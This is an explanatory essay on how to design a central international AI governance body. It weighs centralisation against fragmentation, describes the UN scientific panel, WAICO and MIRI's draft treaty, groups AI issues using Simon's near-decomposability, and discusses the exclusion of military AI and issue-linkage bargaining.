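# How to design a central international AI body: which issues it covers, what its mandate combines and how it decides

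## What a central AI body is, and what would count as a good one

A central international body for artificial intelligence (AI) would be one institution with authority over a range of AI issues, such as the testing of powerful models, military uses, and help for countries with little computing power. No such institution exists as of late 2026. Governments deal with AI through UN agencies, standards organisations, small groups of states and weapons talks, which differ in the issues they cover, their members and their rules. Scholars of international politics call this fragmentation.

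Most fields lie somewhere between the two. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues, and uses trade and the environment as contrasting examples. A regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and decision procedures that states accept in one field, and the trade regime lies near the centralised end. The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers its common rules, the best known of which obliges each member to treat all other members equally, though states still sign regional trade agreements alongside it. Environmental policy lies near the other end, with hundreds of treaties, many of which have their own secretariats, meetings and reporting duties. The UN has an environment programme, but no one is required to refer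 overlaps or conflicts between treaties to it.

Where a body falls in that range depends on the mandate its founding text gives it. A mandate has two parts, scope and functions. Scope is the set of issues the body covers, and functions are the jobs it does on those issues, such as research, standard-setting, inspection, enforcement or aid. The two can vary independently. A forum where states discuss everything about AI but decide nothing has a wide scope and hardly any functions, while an inspectorate that covers only AI chips but can also punish violations has a narrow scope and strong functions. Coherence is the degree to which the parts of a mandate support one another when one body handles them. Scope also affects bargaining, because states in a body that covers several issues can tie agreement or punishment on one issue to another, which is called issue linkage. For example, a government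 might accept a safety rule in return for access to chips.

### The argument of 2020

Whether AI needs such a body became a practical question in 2018, when Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The United States vetoed the plan in the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, and the talks moved to the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy states. Cihon and colleagues drew on the history of other international regimes to weigh six considerations. Political power and efficient participation favour a central body. Slowness and brittleness count against it, and so does the difficulty of combining many members with strict rules. Forum shopping and policy coordination can go either way, depending on the design.

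A single institution with authority over rules and knowledge has more influence on states than several institutions that share it. The WTO is the main example. Part of the evidence is that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade restrictions for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. This side effect is evidence of the WTO's power but doesn't show that the power is beneficial, and it may well have harmed the environment. Environmental policy, by contrast, is divided among several institutions. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace them with hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases that turned out to be a serious problem for the climate. The Kigali Amendment to the Protocol dealt with them only much later.

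One argument for a central body is efficiency, since each extra institution means more travel, more reports and another secretariat to pay for. Unlike rich states, poor states and civil society groups often cannot afford this, so fragmentation can exclude them even if nobody intends it. Each AI institution also needs machine learning experts, who are scarce and expensive.

However, a large institution takes a long time to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26% under the GATT, the tariff agreement that preceded the WTO. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be slow as well, because a few states have far larger stakes in the technology than the rest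 and companies know more about it than governments do.

These figures measure how long many states take to reach a bargain, but they don't compare a central body with a fragmented field, so they support a narrower point than the one they are used to make. Kyoto comes from environmental policy, which is the paper's own example of decentralisation. The WTO did not yet exist during either trade round, and the Uruguay Round had to create it as well as settle tariffs, services and intellectual property. Large bargains are slow, so a central body will face the same delay if it begins with one, but perhaps not otherwise.

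A central body could also prove brittle once it exists. Lobbyists need to win over only one institution, and critics accused the World Health Organization of undue corporate influence during the 2009 influenza pandemic. The features that make an institution stable can also make it hard to reform, as the International Labour Organization found in the 1990s when it tried to change who took part and how it made rules. But a patchwork of institutions is also open to undue influence, because only powerful actors can afford to send people to every meeting.

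The fourth consideration is the trade-off between participation (how many states join, and which ones, which Cihon and colleagues call "breadth") and depth (how far the rules require members to do what they would not have done anyway). Each demand gives some state a reason to stay out, and any state whose membership the others badly want can ask for weaker demands. For example, negotiators of the Paris Agreement on climate change expected that the US Senate would not ratify a treaty with strong obligations, so they chose a system of pledges and reviews that the president could accept without the Senate's approval. All the other parties got the weaker system too, and the United States later left. This trade-off is a bigger problem for a central body than for a patchwork, because a central body's main attraction is having everyone under one set of serious rules. In a patchwork, a state that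 rejects the whole package may still accept a piece of it.

Forum shopping means moving an issue to whichever institution is most likely to give the result one wants. Rich states resisted efforts by the UN's trade and development conference to deal with intellectual property. They moved the subject to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners and some governments used the same tactic to take landmines out of slow weapons talks, which led to the Ottawa Treaty banning the mines. A central body with a firm claim to its issues would discourage both uses of forum shopping, and whether that is good depends on whether the body itself works.

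It is also unclear whether a central body would improve policy coordination. A single institution makes conflicting mandates rarer and gives states one place to talk. But separate institutions can sometimes coordinate without one. Several international organisations have sought emission cuts in their own fields at the request of the UN climate conference. The GATT and many smaller trade treaties eventually merged into the WTO, though this took decades, during which inaction and forum shopping prevailed. Coordination is more pressing for AI because a rule on computing power or data affects nearly every use of the technology.

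Cihon and colleagues also raise a doubt that affects all six considerations. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO had the express support of the United States, and their authority may have rested on American power. If so, an AI body that copied the WTO's structure exactly could still have none of its influence without a similar backer.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a central body could be beneficial if it is well designed and covers a coherent set of issues. But if states lock in a poor structure, they may end up with "a fate worse than fragmentation". Lock-in means that a poor design persists because it is too hard to change or replace, or because someone can block the change. This would be worse than a patchwork partly because so much depends on a single body, whereas a patchwork would fail as completely only if all its institutions failed at once. An ineffective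 central body also takes the place of a better one that states might have built, and its public failure can discredit later proposals.

Both halves of the conclusion concern what could happen. Cihon and colleagues do not estimate how likely either is, and they say they are agnostic about the particular design, but they insist that details such as agendas and decision procedures matter greatly. For example, if a body works by consensus, adopting a decision only if no member present formally objects, every member has a veto. Another decision rule (the share and kind of votes that a decision needs) could remove the veto without changing the body's scope, functions or membership. Two equally centralised bodies might therefore perform quite differently.

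In the meantime, they advised watching the patchwork of institutions to see whether they contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps. The journal version, *Fragmentation and the Future*, keeps the same conditional conclusion and applies the trade-offs to the possible development of high-level machine intelligence, machines that outperform human workers at every task.

### Five tests of a good outcome

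A claim that a central AI body "could be beneficial" needs a standard of benefit. The most important test is whether the problem is smaller than it would have been without the body. Nobody can observe that alternative, and comparing the number of AI accidents before and after the body opens will not settle the question. Accidents might fall because engineers have built safer systems, or rise even though the body has prevented many. The alternative may also include other institutions. If the new body draws staff and attention away from existing institutions that work, it has to do better than they did.

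A second test is whether the states that matter take part, and which states matter depends on the problem. Limits on training the largest models need the participation of the few countries whose companies train them, however many other countries sign. Help with testing AI systems in neglected languages needs the participation of countries where people speak those languages.

Another test is whether members follow the rules. This test is easy to pass on its own, because members can fully comply with a rule that requires nothing new. It therefore has to be combined with depth. The Paris system, for example, imposes few legal obligations, so members have little to disobey.

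A good body must also make decisions in time. The Kyoto Protocol took eleven years from the start of negotiations to entry into force. At that pace, an AI treaty whose negotiations began in late 2026 would not bind its parties until late 2037.

Finally, members must be able to correct errors. The Montreal Protocol unintentionally promoted hydrofluorocarbons, which are greenhouse gases, and its serious failing was that the parties took nearly three decades to agree to control them. Founders of an AI body will know less about their subject than the ozone negotiators knew about theirs, and their knowledge will go out of date faster.

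The last four tests matter mostly because of the first. A body can act on time, attract wide participation, secure compliance and be easy to amend while doing nothing about the problem. But results on the first test come late, sometimes by decades, and the others can show early on that a body is failing. They also conflict with one another. The Paris negotiators, for example, accepted shallower commitments to get more countries to take part.

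### Three designs for AI

The choice has become more concrete since 2020. The UN has set up two institutions, China has led the founding of another outside the UN, and a research institute has drafted a treaty that would create a much stronger one.

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The General Assembly settled the details on 26 August 2025, when it adopted *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve three-year terms and, as Geo News reported in *UN establishes expert panel to guide global governance of AI*, use evidence to assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others. Both exclude military AI, according to a July 2025 draft of the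 resolution, the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025). The first Dialogue took place in July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), described it as an independent intergovernmental organization that promotes cooperation and global governance and steers AI in a beneficial, safe and fair direction. WAICO is headquartered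 in Shanghai and, as Caixin Global (2026) noted, operates outside the UN system; its founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On 6 November, China became the first state to ratify the agreement, through a decision of its legislature that Beijing Daily published as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). By then WAICO had 38 founding members, and a foreign ministry spokesman promised practical cooperation and training for the Global South, as Cao and Sun (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

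The draft treaty of November 2025 comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely. The main instrument is a compute threshold, which applies rules to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). They argue that participation must extend beyond one or two countries. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and if both countries stopped without binding others, the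 next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They concede that the treaty would give up useful AI capabilities and impose costs on industry, and that it does not yet have the necessary political support. They offer it as an end goal and propose stages for reaching it.

None of the three is an AI counterpart of the WTO by the 2020 definition. The UN pair covers many civilian issues but cannot compel anyone, so on the five tests it has participation but still needs to have an effect on the problem. WAICO is a treaty organisation whose work has barely begun. MIRI's proposed coalition is designed to have an effect through strong powers over a narrow set of activities, but it does not yet exist and would need to attract participants.

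### The call from Bridgetown

Interest among governments has grown quickly. At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, attended by more than 250 delegates from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society (Tan, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, 2026). In the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, the summit asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of processors, so that every country would have some computing power.

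At the summit, Guterres asked for investment and also urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His proposed elements include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can put them into practice. These are mostly functions, and he left the rest of the design to the states. According to allAfrica, though, he insisted that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because no other body represents the whole world. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted small states that buy AI services to be able to cut those services off in an emergency. The French president, Emmanuel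 Macron, suggested in a video message that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

A year can be enough for states to found a body for cooperation or dialogue. WAICO went from proposal to signature in just under twelve months, and the UN took eleven to turn the Global Digital Compact into terms for its Panel and Dialogue. Independent oversight of the most advanced models is harder to agree on because it would constrain the few states and companies that lead the field. The nearest precedent for such constraints may be the Kyoto Protocol. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so he will not be there to press for oversight.

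## Which AI issues belong together

The elements Guterres proposed at Bridgetown are mostly functions, so they leave open which issues a future body would cover. Cihon and colleagues recommend a coherent set of issues but don't explain how to recognise one. They mention two possible sets, the hardware that AI runs on and high-risk applications such as cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons and high-level machine intelligence. A body for hardware would deal mainly with chip makers and a body for high-risk applications mainly with armed forces, so a designer needs some way to choose between them.

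### Whether AI is one field

Some critics think AI should not be treated as a single field, because it is a collection of disparate technologies whose risks differ from one industry to the next. A self-driving car, a program that reads X-rays and a chatbot have different users, fail in different ways and mostly have different regulators already. Cihon and colleagues find this objection important but not entirely convincing. They reply that environment and energy also have blurred boundaries, yet many countries have ministries for them, and problems of definition have hardly featured in debates about centralising either.

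The reply shows that a field can have an institution without having clear boundaries. It gives weaker support to an international body, because a cabinet can decide between a country's environment and energy ministries when both claim an issue, but no equivalent authority exists over international organisations. Environmental policy is also the standard example of a fragmented field at the international level, so the comparison could just as well suggest that AI governance will be fragmented too.

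A better answer to the critics is that AI has changed since 2020, when most systems did one job. According to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, many products now run on foundation models, which developers train on massive datasets to perform general tasks. A hospital and a bank may therefore use the same model. They still need regulators who understand hospitals and banks, but the model's developer now makes some of the decisions that affect both.

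### Grouping what interacts

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an American economist and AI pioneer, studied the more general problem of how complicated systems divide into parts. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Well-insulated walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, temperatures vary widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

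Simon describes the building with a matrix of coefficients r_ij, each giving the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. In his example, the coefficient is 100 for neighbouring cubicles in the same room, 1 or 2 for neighbours on opposite sides of a room wall, and zero for cubicles with no common wall. When the cubicles are listed room by room, all the large coefficients fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and those outside the blocks are small. In any system with such a matrix, each block behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, each block depends on the others only through an aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

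In institutional design, the cubicles are issues, and r_ij is how much a decision on issue i changes the problem on issue j. Issues with large coefficients between them belong in one body, while those with small coefficients can go to separate bodies. The separate bodies then need to share only the equivalent of a room's temperature, such as the number of AI chips in a region. Simon applied the idea to organisations, where employees interact more within their own department than outside it, and compared the boundaries between departments to the walls between the rooms.

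The grouping depends on ε, the strength below which links between issues are ignored. If a designer sets it high, every issue gets its own institution. If she sets it very low, everything goes into a single body, because almost any two AI issues are at least slightly related. Nobody has measured how strong the links between AI issues are, and a link need not be equally strong in both directions. For example, a limit on training large models would affect what attackers can do with AI, but a treaty against cyberattacks would have little effect on training. Simon also noted that consumption does not fit neatly into one block of the economy, because it has strong links to most other parts. Computing power is similarly linked to most other AI issues.

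### Five tests of coherence

Near-decomposability only concerns how issues interact. A designer also needs to know whether one staff could handle the issues together and whether states would allow it, which makes five tests in all.

A control point is a place where a regulator can intervene, such as a factory that makes AI chips. If two issues share a control point, one inspection or licence can serve both, whereas two separate bodies might give the same company contradictory orders. Issues grouped together should also depend on the same states and firms. Otherwise, countries that matter for one issue get a say over another that hardly concerns them. It also helps if the issues require the same expertise, because specialists are scarce. Simon's interaction test is whether solving one problem makes another better or worse.

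The final test is whether states' interests divide in the same way on each issue. If they do, one group of willing states can move ahead on everything. If they don't, a quarrel over one issue can hold up agreement on another, although states with different interests can also trade concessions. The other four tests concern how well one body could do the work, while this one concerns whether states would create it.

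### Six issues compared

The table applies the tests to six issues. Frontier training means the training of the most advanced general-purpose models. The entries are rough judgements.

| Issue | Control point | States and firms that matter most | Expertise | Strongest interactions | How states divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on frontier training | AI chips and large data centres | United States, China, a few developers and chip makers | Machine learning, chips | Cyberattack, biological misuse, access | The leaders bear most of the cost and distrust each other |
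| AI-enabled cyberattack | Models before release; security of the software under attack | Frontier developers, software makers, states with strong cyber forces | Machine learning, computer security | Frontier training | States with superior technology resist limits |
| Biological misuse | Models before release; suppliers of synthetic DNA | Frontier developers, biotechnology firms, states with advanced laboratories | Machine learning, biology | Frontier training | Hardly any state defends it; they differ over inspection |
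| Autonomous weapons | Military purchasing and rules of use | Military powers, arms makers | Law of war, weapons engineering | Weak, except through shared models | A large majority against a few military powers |
| Privacy | Personal data and whoever holds it | Nearly all states, very many firms | Data protection law, computer security | Weak | By national policy on surveillance and data |
| Access for poorer countries | Chips and models, but also money and skills | United States, China, cloud companies, recipient countries | Development finance, education, engineering | Frontier training; misuse, through open models | Countries with little computing power against those with a lot |

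Frontier training, cyberattack and biological misuse form the most coherent group. A developer can test a new model for dangerous skills in computer security and biology before releasing it, and a limit on training would slow the growth of both. The European Union already combines the two in its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, which Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. Under the code, developers of the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm must assess four risks by default: cyber offence, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. By January 2026 most major Western developers had signed, although Meta had refused and xAI had accepted only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese company had endorsed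 the code. The code therefore shows that developers can deal with these risks in one procedure, but not that the United States and China would accept the same grouping in a treaty.

The tests conflict most on cyberattacks. Cyberattacks share a control point, companies and much of the relevant expertise with frontier training, but their politics are closer to those of autonomous weapons. Cihon and colleagues point out that states with superior technology have broadly opposed both a ban on such weapons and a convention on cyberwar. Governments want protection from cyberattacks but also want to be able to carry them out. Biological weapons are an easier subject because nearly every state has joined the 1972 treaty that bans them. A central body would attract more members if it covered criminal misuse but left out states' own cyber operations. However, a developer's test of a model couldn't distinguish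 the two, because the same skills are useful to both criminals and armies.

Autonomous weapons, which identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, fit badly with the other issues. If they were negotiated in the same package as biological misuse, disagreement over them would delay action on biological misuse too. In December 2025, 164 states voted for a General Assembly resolution that expressed concern about autonomous weapons. Six voted against, including the United States, Russia and Israel, and China abstained. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main forum for the subject, failed to agree on negotiating a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were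 open to negotiating them, but the CCW works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were opposed. A group of government experts now has two more years to draft a text, and states will then decide whether to make it binding.

Access to AI for poorer countries and control of frontier training both depend on who holds computing power. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power of the world's leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%, as The Next Web (2026) reported from the first study by the UN's scientific panel. The two countries would therefore have to agree both to limit their own training and to supply computing power to others. But chip inspectors would know little about solving the other problems the panel found. According to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026), the panel found that 118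 countries take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and that existing models learn from only a fraction of the world's 7,000 or more languages.

The more that access to AI gives poorer countries control over hardware, the stronger the case for handling it alongside limits on frontier training. A ministry that uses a foreign company's model over the internet adds hardly any work for inspectors. But a strict limit on large data centres might prevent the regional pools of processors that participants at Bridgetown proposed, and pools that no one inspected could make the limit unenforceable. Which kind of access poorer countries should get is controversial. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* criticised the panel for identifying the concentration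 of computing power, data and talent as a problem without recommending reforms that would redistribute control over them.

Privacy has the weakest connection to the other issues. Regulating it means controlling personal data, which very many firms hold, and a small model can violate privacy as easily as a large one. A body that oversees frontier training could leave privacy to data protection authorities with little loss.

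When the tests give different results, interaction should count most. A body can hire experts it lacks, but if two separate bodies ignore a strong interaction between their issues, each can succeed at its own task while making the other's harder.

### How an ozone treaty promoted greenhouse gases

The best-known case is the Montreal Protocol's promotion of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are safe for ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. The treaty's founders had defined its scope by a single risk, damage to the ozone layer. Cihon and colleagues attribute the conflict with climate policy to the lack of a central authority over environmental treaties. The parties to the Protocol did not agree to phase down HFCs until the Kigali Amendment of 2016 (Cihon and colleagues give the year as 2015), and even then they allowed a long time for it.

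By the coherence tests, ozone and refrigerants' effect on the climate belonged together. Many of the same chemical companies made the old refrigerants and the new ones, and atmospheric scientists could judge both. The chemicals that HFCs replaced were also strong greenhouse gases, so the switch helped the climate at first. The harm grew later, as the world used more refrigerators and air conditioners. This fits Simon's account, in which parts that are nearly independent in the short run affect each other in the long run through an aggregate, here the total amount of HFCs. Separate bodies can manage such a link if they exchange the right figure and someone has to act on it. Rich countries reported their HFC emissions under the Kyoto Protocol, but the ozone parties did not have to act on those reports.

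A single environmental organisation might not have acted sooner, since the industry and its customers would still have wanted HFCs. The parties also solved the problem without merging any treaties. They extended the ozone treaty to HFCs, which do not harm ozone, because it already covered the companies that made them. In effect, they widened the treaty's scope from a particular risk to an industry's products.

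Open models could cause a similar conflict in AI. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Global Dialogue discusses both safe AI systems and the development of open-source software and open models. WAICO's tasks also include encouraging an open-source ecosystem. Open models help poorer countries because anyone can run and adapt them without a foreign company's permission. But a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A body responsible only for access might promote such models for years and count this as a success, much as the ozone parties did with HFCs.

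### The dispute over a World Environment Organization

Conflicts like the one over HFCs contributed to a long debate about whether to put environmental policy under a World Environment Organization. The political scientist Frank Biermann argued for one. Daniel Esty and Maria Ivanova, specialists in environmental governance, also wanted a stronger centre, designed around the functions the world needed it to perform. Cihon and colleagues draw on this work to argue that a central body is more efficient.

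Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar who had run the secretariat of the UN's biodiversity treaty, warned in 2000 against centralising environmental governance. Cihon and colleagues cite him for the worry that a grand reorganisation can make matters worse because it is expensive to negotiate, diverts political attention from the problems themselves, and moves discussions away from the most experienced bodies. States never created a central environmental organisation, and the UN's environmental arm is still a programme.

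The two sides' arguments apply to different groups of issues. Ozone and climate involve some of the same chemicals and companies, so the case for coordinating them is strong. Ozone and the spread of deserts have almost nothing in common, so merging them would bring only the drawbacks Juma describes. States have since chosen a compromise for the treaties on hazardous waste, trade in dangerous chemicals and long-lasting pollutants, which remain legally separate but share a secretariat.

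Among AI issues, Juma's point about experience applies best to autonomous weapons, which diplomats in Geneva have discussed for more than a decade. States also chose Geneva over New York for the first UN exchanges on other military uses of AI, which Bruun and colleagues take as a sign that states wanted to use the knowledge there. No comparable international body has decades of experience with frontier AI training, so centralising that issue would be less disruptive.

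### Technology, application, risk or input

The drafters of a founding text still have to define the group of issues it covers. They can do this by technology, application, risk or input, and each choice causes different problems.

The UN's Global Dialogue comes closest to a scope based on technology. Its subjects include human rights, language, capacity gaps, and the compatibility of national rules. Few civilian issues fall outside such a list, but it is unclear what counts as AI. Cihon and colleagues include any machine system that functions "appropriately and with foresight in its environment", and Bruun and colleagues treat AI as a catch-all term for computational techniques that solve problems that once required human thought. A spam filter could qualify under either definition. Such a broad scope matters little for a discussion forum, but it would give an inspectorate far too many systems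 to inspect.

Many governments prefer to start from applications. When the UN asked for views on military AI in 2025, many of the states that answered wanted rules based on how people use AI, as Bruun and colleagues report. The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a Cambridge policy paper based on 714 documents from the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO, also favours cooperation in specific domains over comprehensive agreement on broad principles. It argues that practical achievements would then lead to further progress, but policy documents are better evidence of what organisations discuss than of what works. Dividing the subject lets states accept some parts without the rest. Cihon and colleagues mention a proposal to split military AI into treaties on testing standards, liability and limits on use, so that powerful states might join at least a few of them.

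Each application needs a definition, and states will fight over it. In the CCW talks, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of autonomous weapons. Most states wanted to delete it, partly because it might exempt weapons that injure people or damage property without killing anyone. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets, to exclude guided missiles. Others, including New Zealand and the United Kingdom, thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" might narrow the talks too much. Bruun and colleagues attribute these seemingly technical disputes to states' vested interests in which weapons a future agreement would leave out.

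A scope based on risk makes the body's purpose clear and can outlast a change in technology, but members have to agree on which risks count. The first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, focused on the dangers of the most advanced models. In Paris in February 2025, the hosts broadened the agenda to subjects such as inclusion, work and sustainability. People who wanted commitments on advanced AI were disappointed, while critics of that focus welcomed a discussion of bias and the energy use of large models. A body responsible for one risk can also ignore how its remedies affect other risks, as the HFC case shows.

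Inputs such as chips are easier to count than applications or risks. A rule on computing power also affects many uses at once, and two countries hold about 90% of the relevant capacity. MIRI's draft treaty relies on a compute threshold. But an input rule on its own can't distinguish a model for medical research from one for cyberattacks, and it misses harms that need little computing power, including most privacy violations. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve.

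The EU uses both inputs and risks to define the scope of its AI rules. The AI Act of 2024 presumed that models trained with more than 10^25 operations posed a systemic risk and placed duties on their developers, and the Code of Practice then listed the risks for them to assess. An international body for frontier training, cyberattack and biological misuse could define its scope in the same way.

### Civilian AI only

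WAICO and the UN's Panel and Dialogue all limit their scope by application, leaving out military AI. At the UN, this limit became stricter during the negotiations. The second revision of the draft resolution, published in June (UN, 2025), used "non-military" only to describe the Global Digital Compact, the agreement behind the Panel and Dialogue. The third revision (UN, 2025) extended the limit to the resolution itself, and the fourth, dated 17 July, also applied it to the activities of the Panel and Dialogue. The final resolution kept this wording.

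Article 3 of WAICO's founding agreement limits the organization to non-military AI, according to Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. The UN's work on military AI has the opposite limit. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, does not cover civilian AI.

Leaving out military AI makes agreement easier. Brazil is in the group of states that led the push for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and Russia opposes such a treaty, yet both signed the WAICO agreement. At the UN, states adopted the terms of the Panel and Dialogue without a vote. But five states, including the United States and Russia, voted against a December 2025 resolution that only arranged informal exchanges on military AI. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that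 the United States stayed away from those exchanges in June 2026 and that Russia's representative adamantly opposed any binding measures.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect, because the Panel and Dialogue have no power over anyone and would be easy to accept anyway. The restriction also did not win over the United States, which missed the Dialogue's launch in September 2025 and argued in the Security Council that centralised control and global governance would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments.

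The cost of the restriction became visible in the war that the United States began against Iran in February 2026. An AI model that can help to draft a marketing email also helped in the attacks, as Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, observed. The model was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it had been part of the Maven Smart System since late 2024. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield. With Claude added, commanders could generate lists of targets, rank them by importance and get new lists from damage reports within minutes. Maven helped US forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as would have been possible before it existed, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven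 Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon rejected these conditions, excluded the company from defence contracts and recruited competitors, including OpenAI. The restrictions were a supplier's terms, so the Pentagon could escape them by changing suppliers. No international body had a mandate to deal with the model as a whole. The UN's scientific panel may study Claude as an office assistant, and the military talks may discuss the Pentagon's Maven system, even though a tendency to give confident wrong answers is the same fault in an office and in a command centre.

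The same gap would weaken limits on frontier training even more. If inspectors could visit only civilian data centres, a government could exempt a large training run by declaring it military. The division is also becoming harder to maintain as governments combine military and civilian AI policy. The EU has traditionally kept the two apart, but its October 2025 strategy for spreading AI through the economy made defence one of eleven priority sectors.

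The International Atomic Energy Agency works at a similar boundary, checking civilian nuclear material to detect whether a state has diverted any to weapons. But uranium taken from a civilian plant is missing from its stocks, whereas an army can copy an AI model without removing the original. An AI body would therefore have to apply its rules before anyone makes the copy, by covering the chips, training and testing of every powerful general-purpose model, whoever the customer is. The weapons talks in Geneva could continue to cover how soldiers use the models. This would close most of the gap, but the leading military powers would have to let inspectors into data centres that the civilian restriction now allows them to keep closed.

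## What a wide agenda does to bargaining

Leaving out military AI made it easier for states to agree on WAICO and on the UN's Panel and Dialogue. But adding an issue can also make agreement easier, because negotiators then have something to offer a state that would otherwise refuse. This benefit of issue linkage is one of the main reasons to give a central body a wide scope, despite the risk that a dispute over one issue holds up the others.

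Conconi (2018), in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, surveys the economic theory of linkage using Giovanni Maggi's classification. States can settle several issues in one bargain, punish a violation on one issue by withdrawing cooperation on another, or use the benefits of one agreement to make states join another.

### Two deals that fail alone

Suppose one state makes advanced AI chips and another wants to buy them. The exporter wants inspectors in the importer's data centres, and the importer wants the exporter to lift its limits on chip sales. The table gives invented values for what each state gains or loses compared with no agreement.

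| Deal | Exporter | Importer |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection only | +5 | −2 |
| Chip sales only | −3 | +4 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

The importer rejects inspection on its own and the exporter rejects chip sales on their own, but both accept the package.

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, derived this argument from the economics of exchange. They observed that most well-known proposals for linkage in their day had a different motive, which was to extend a country's dominant position or veto in one area to others. The exporter could do the same by threatening to cut off chips that the importer already buys. If losing those chips would leave the importer worse off by 4 and inspection would leave it worse off by 2, it would accept inspection and end up worse off than before the talks. Both kinds of linkage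 produce a signed agreement, but once the threat has passed, the importer has a reason to keep only the mutually beneficial one.

Money could replace the second issue. If the exporter paid the importer 3 to accept inspection, the exporter would gain 2 and the importer 1. Governments rarely make such payments, as Conconi notes, so they have to find other issues to trade. In theory they should negotiate everything at once, since any issue might supply the missing concession. But bargaining takes time and effort. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) reports that Tollison and Willett and another early theorist of linkage, James Sebenius, already stressed this. The number of possible exchanges also grows faster than the number of issues, from one pair with two issues to 105 pairs with fifteen.

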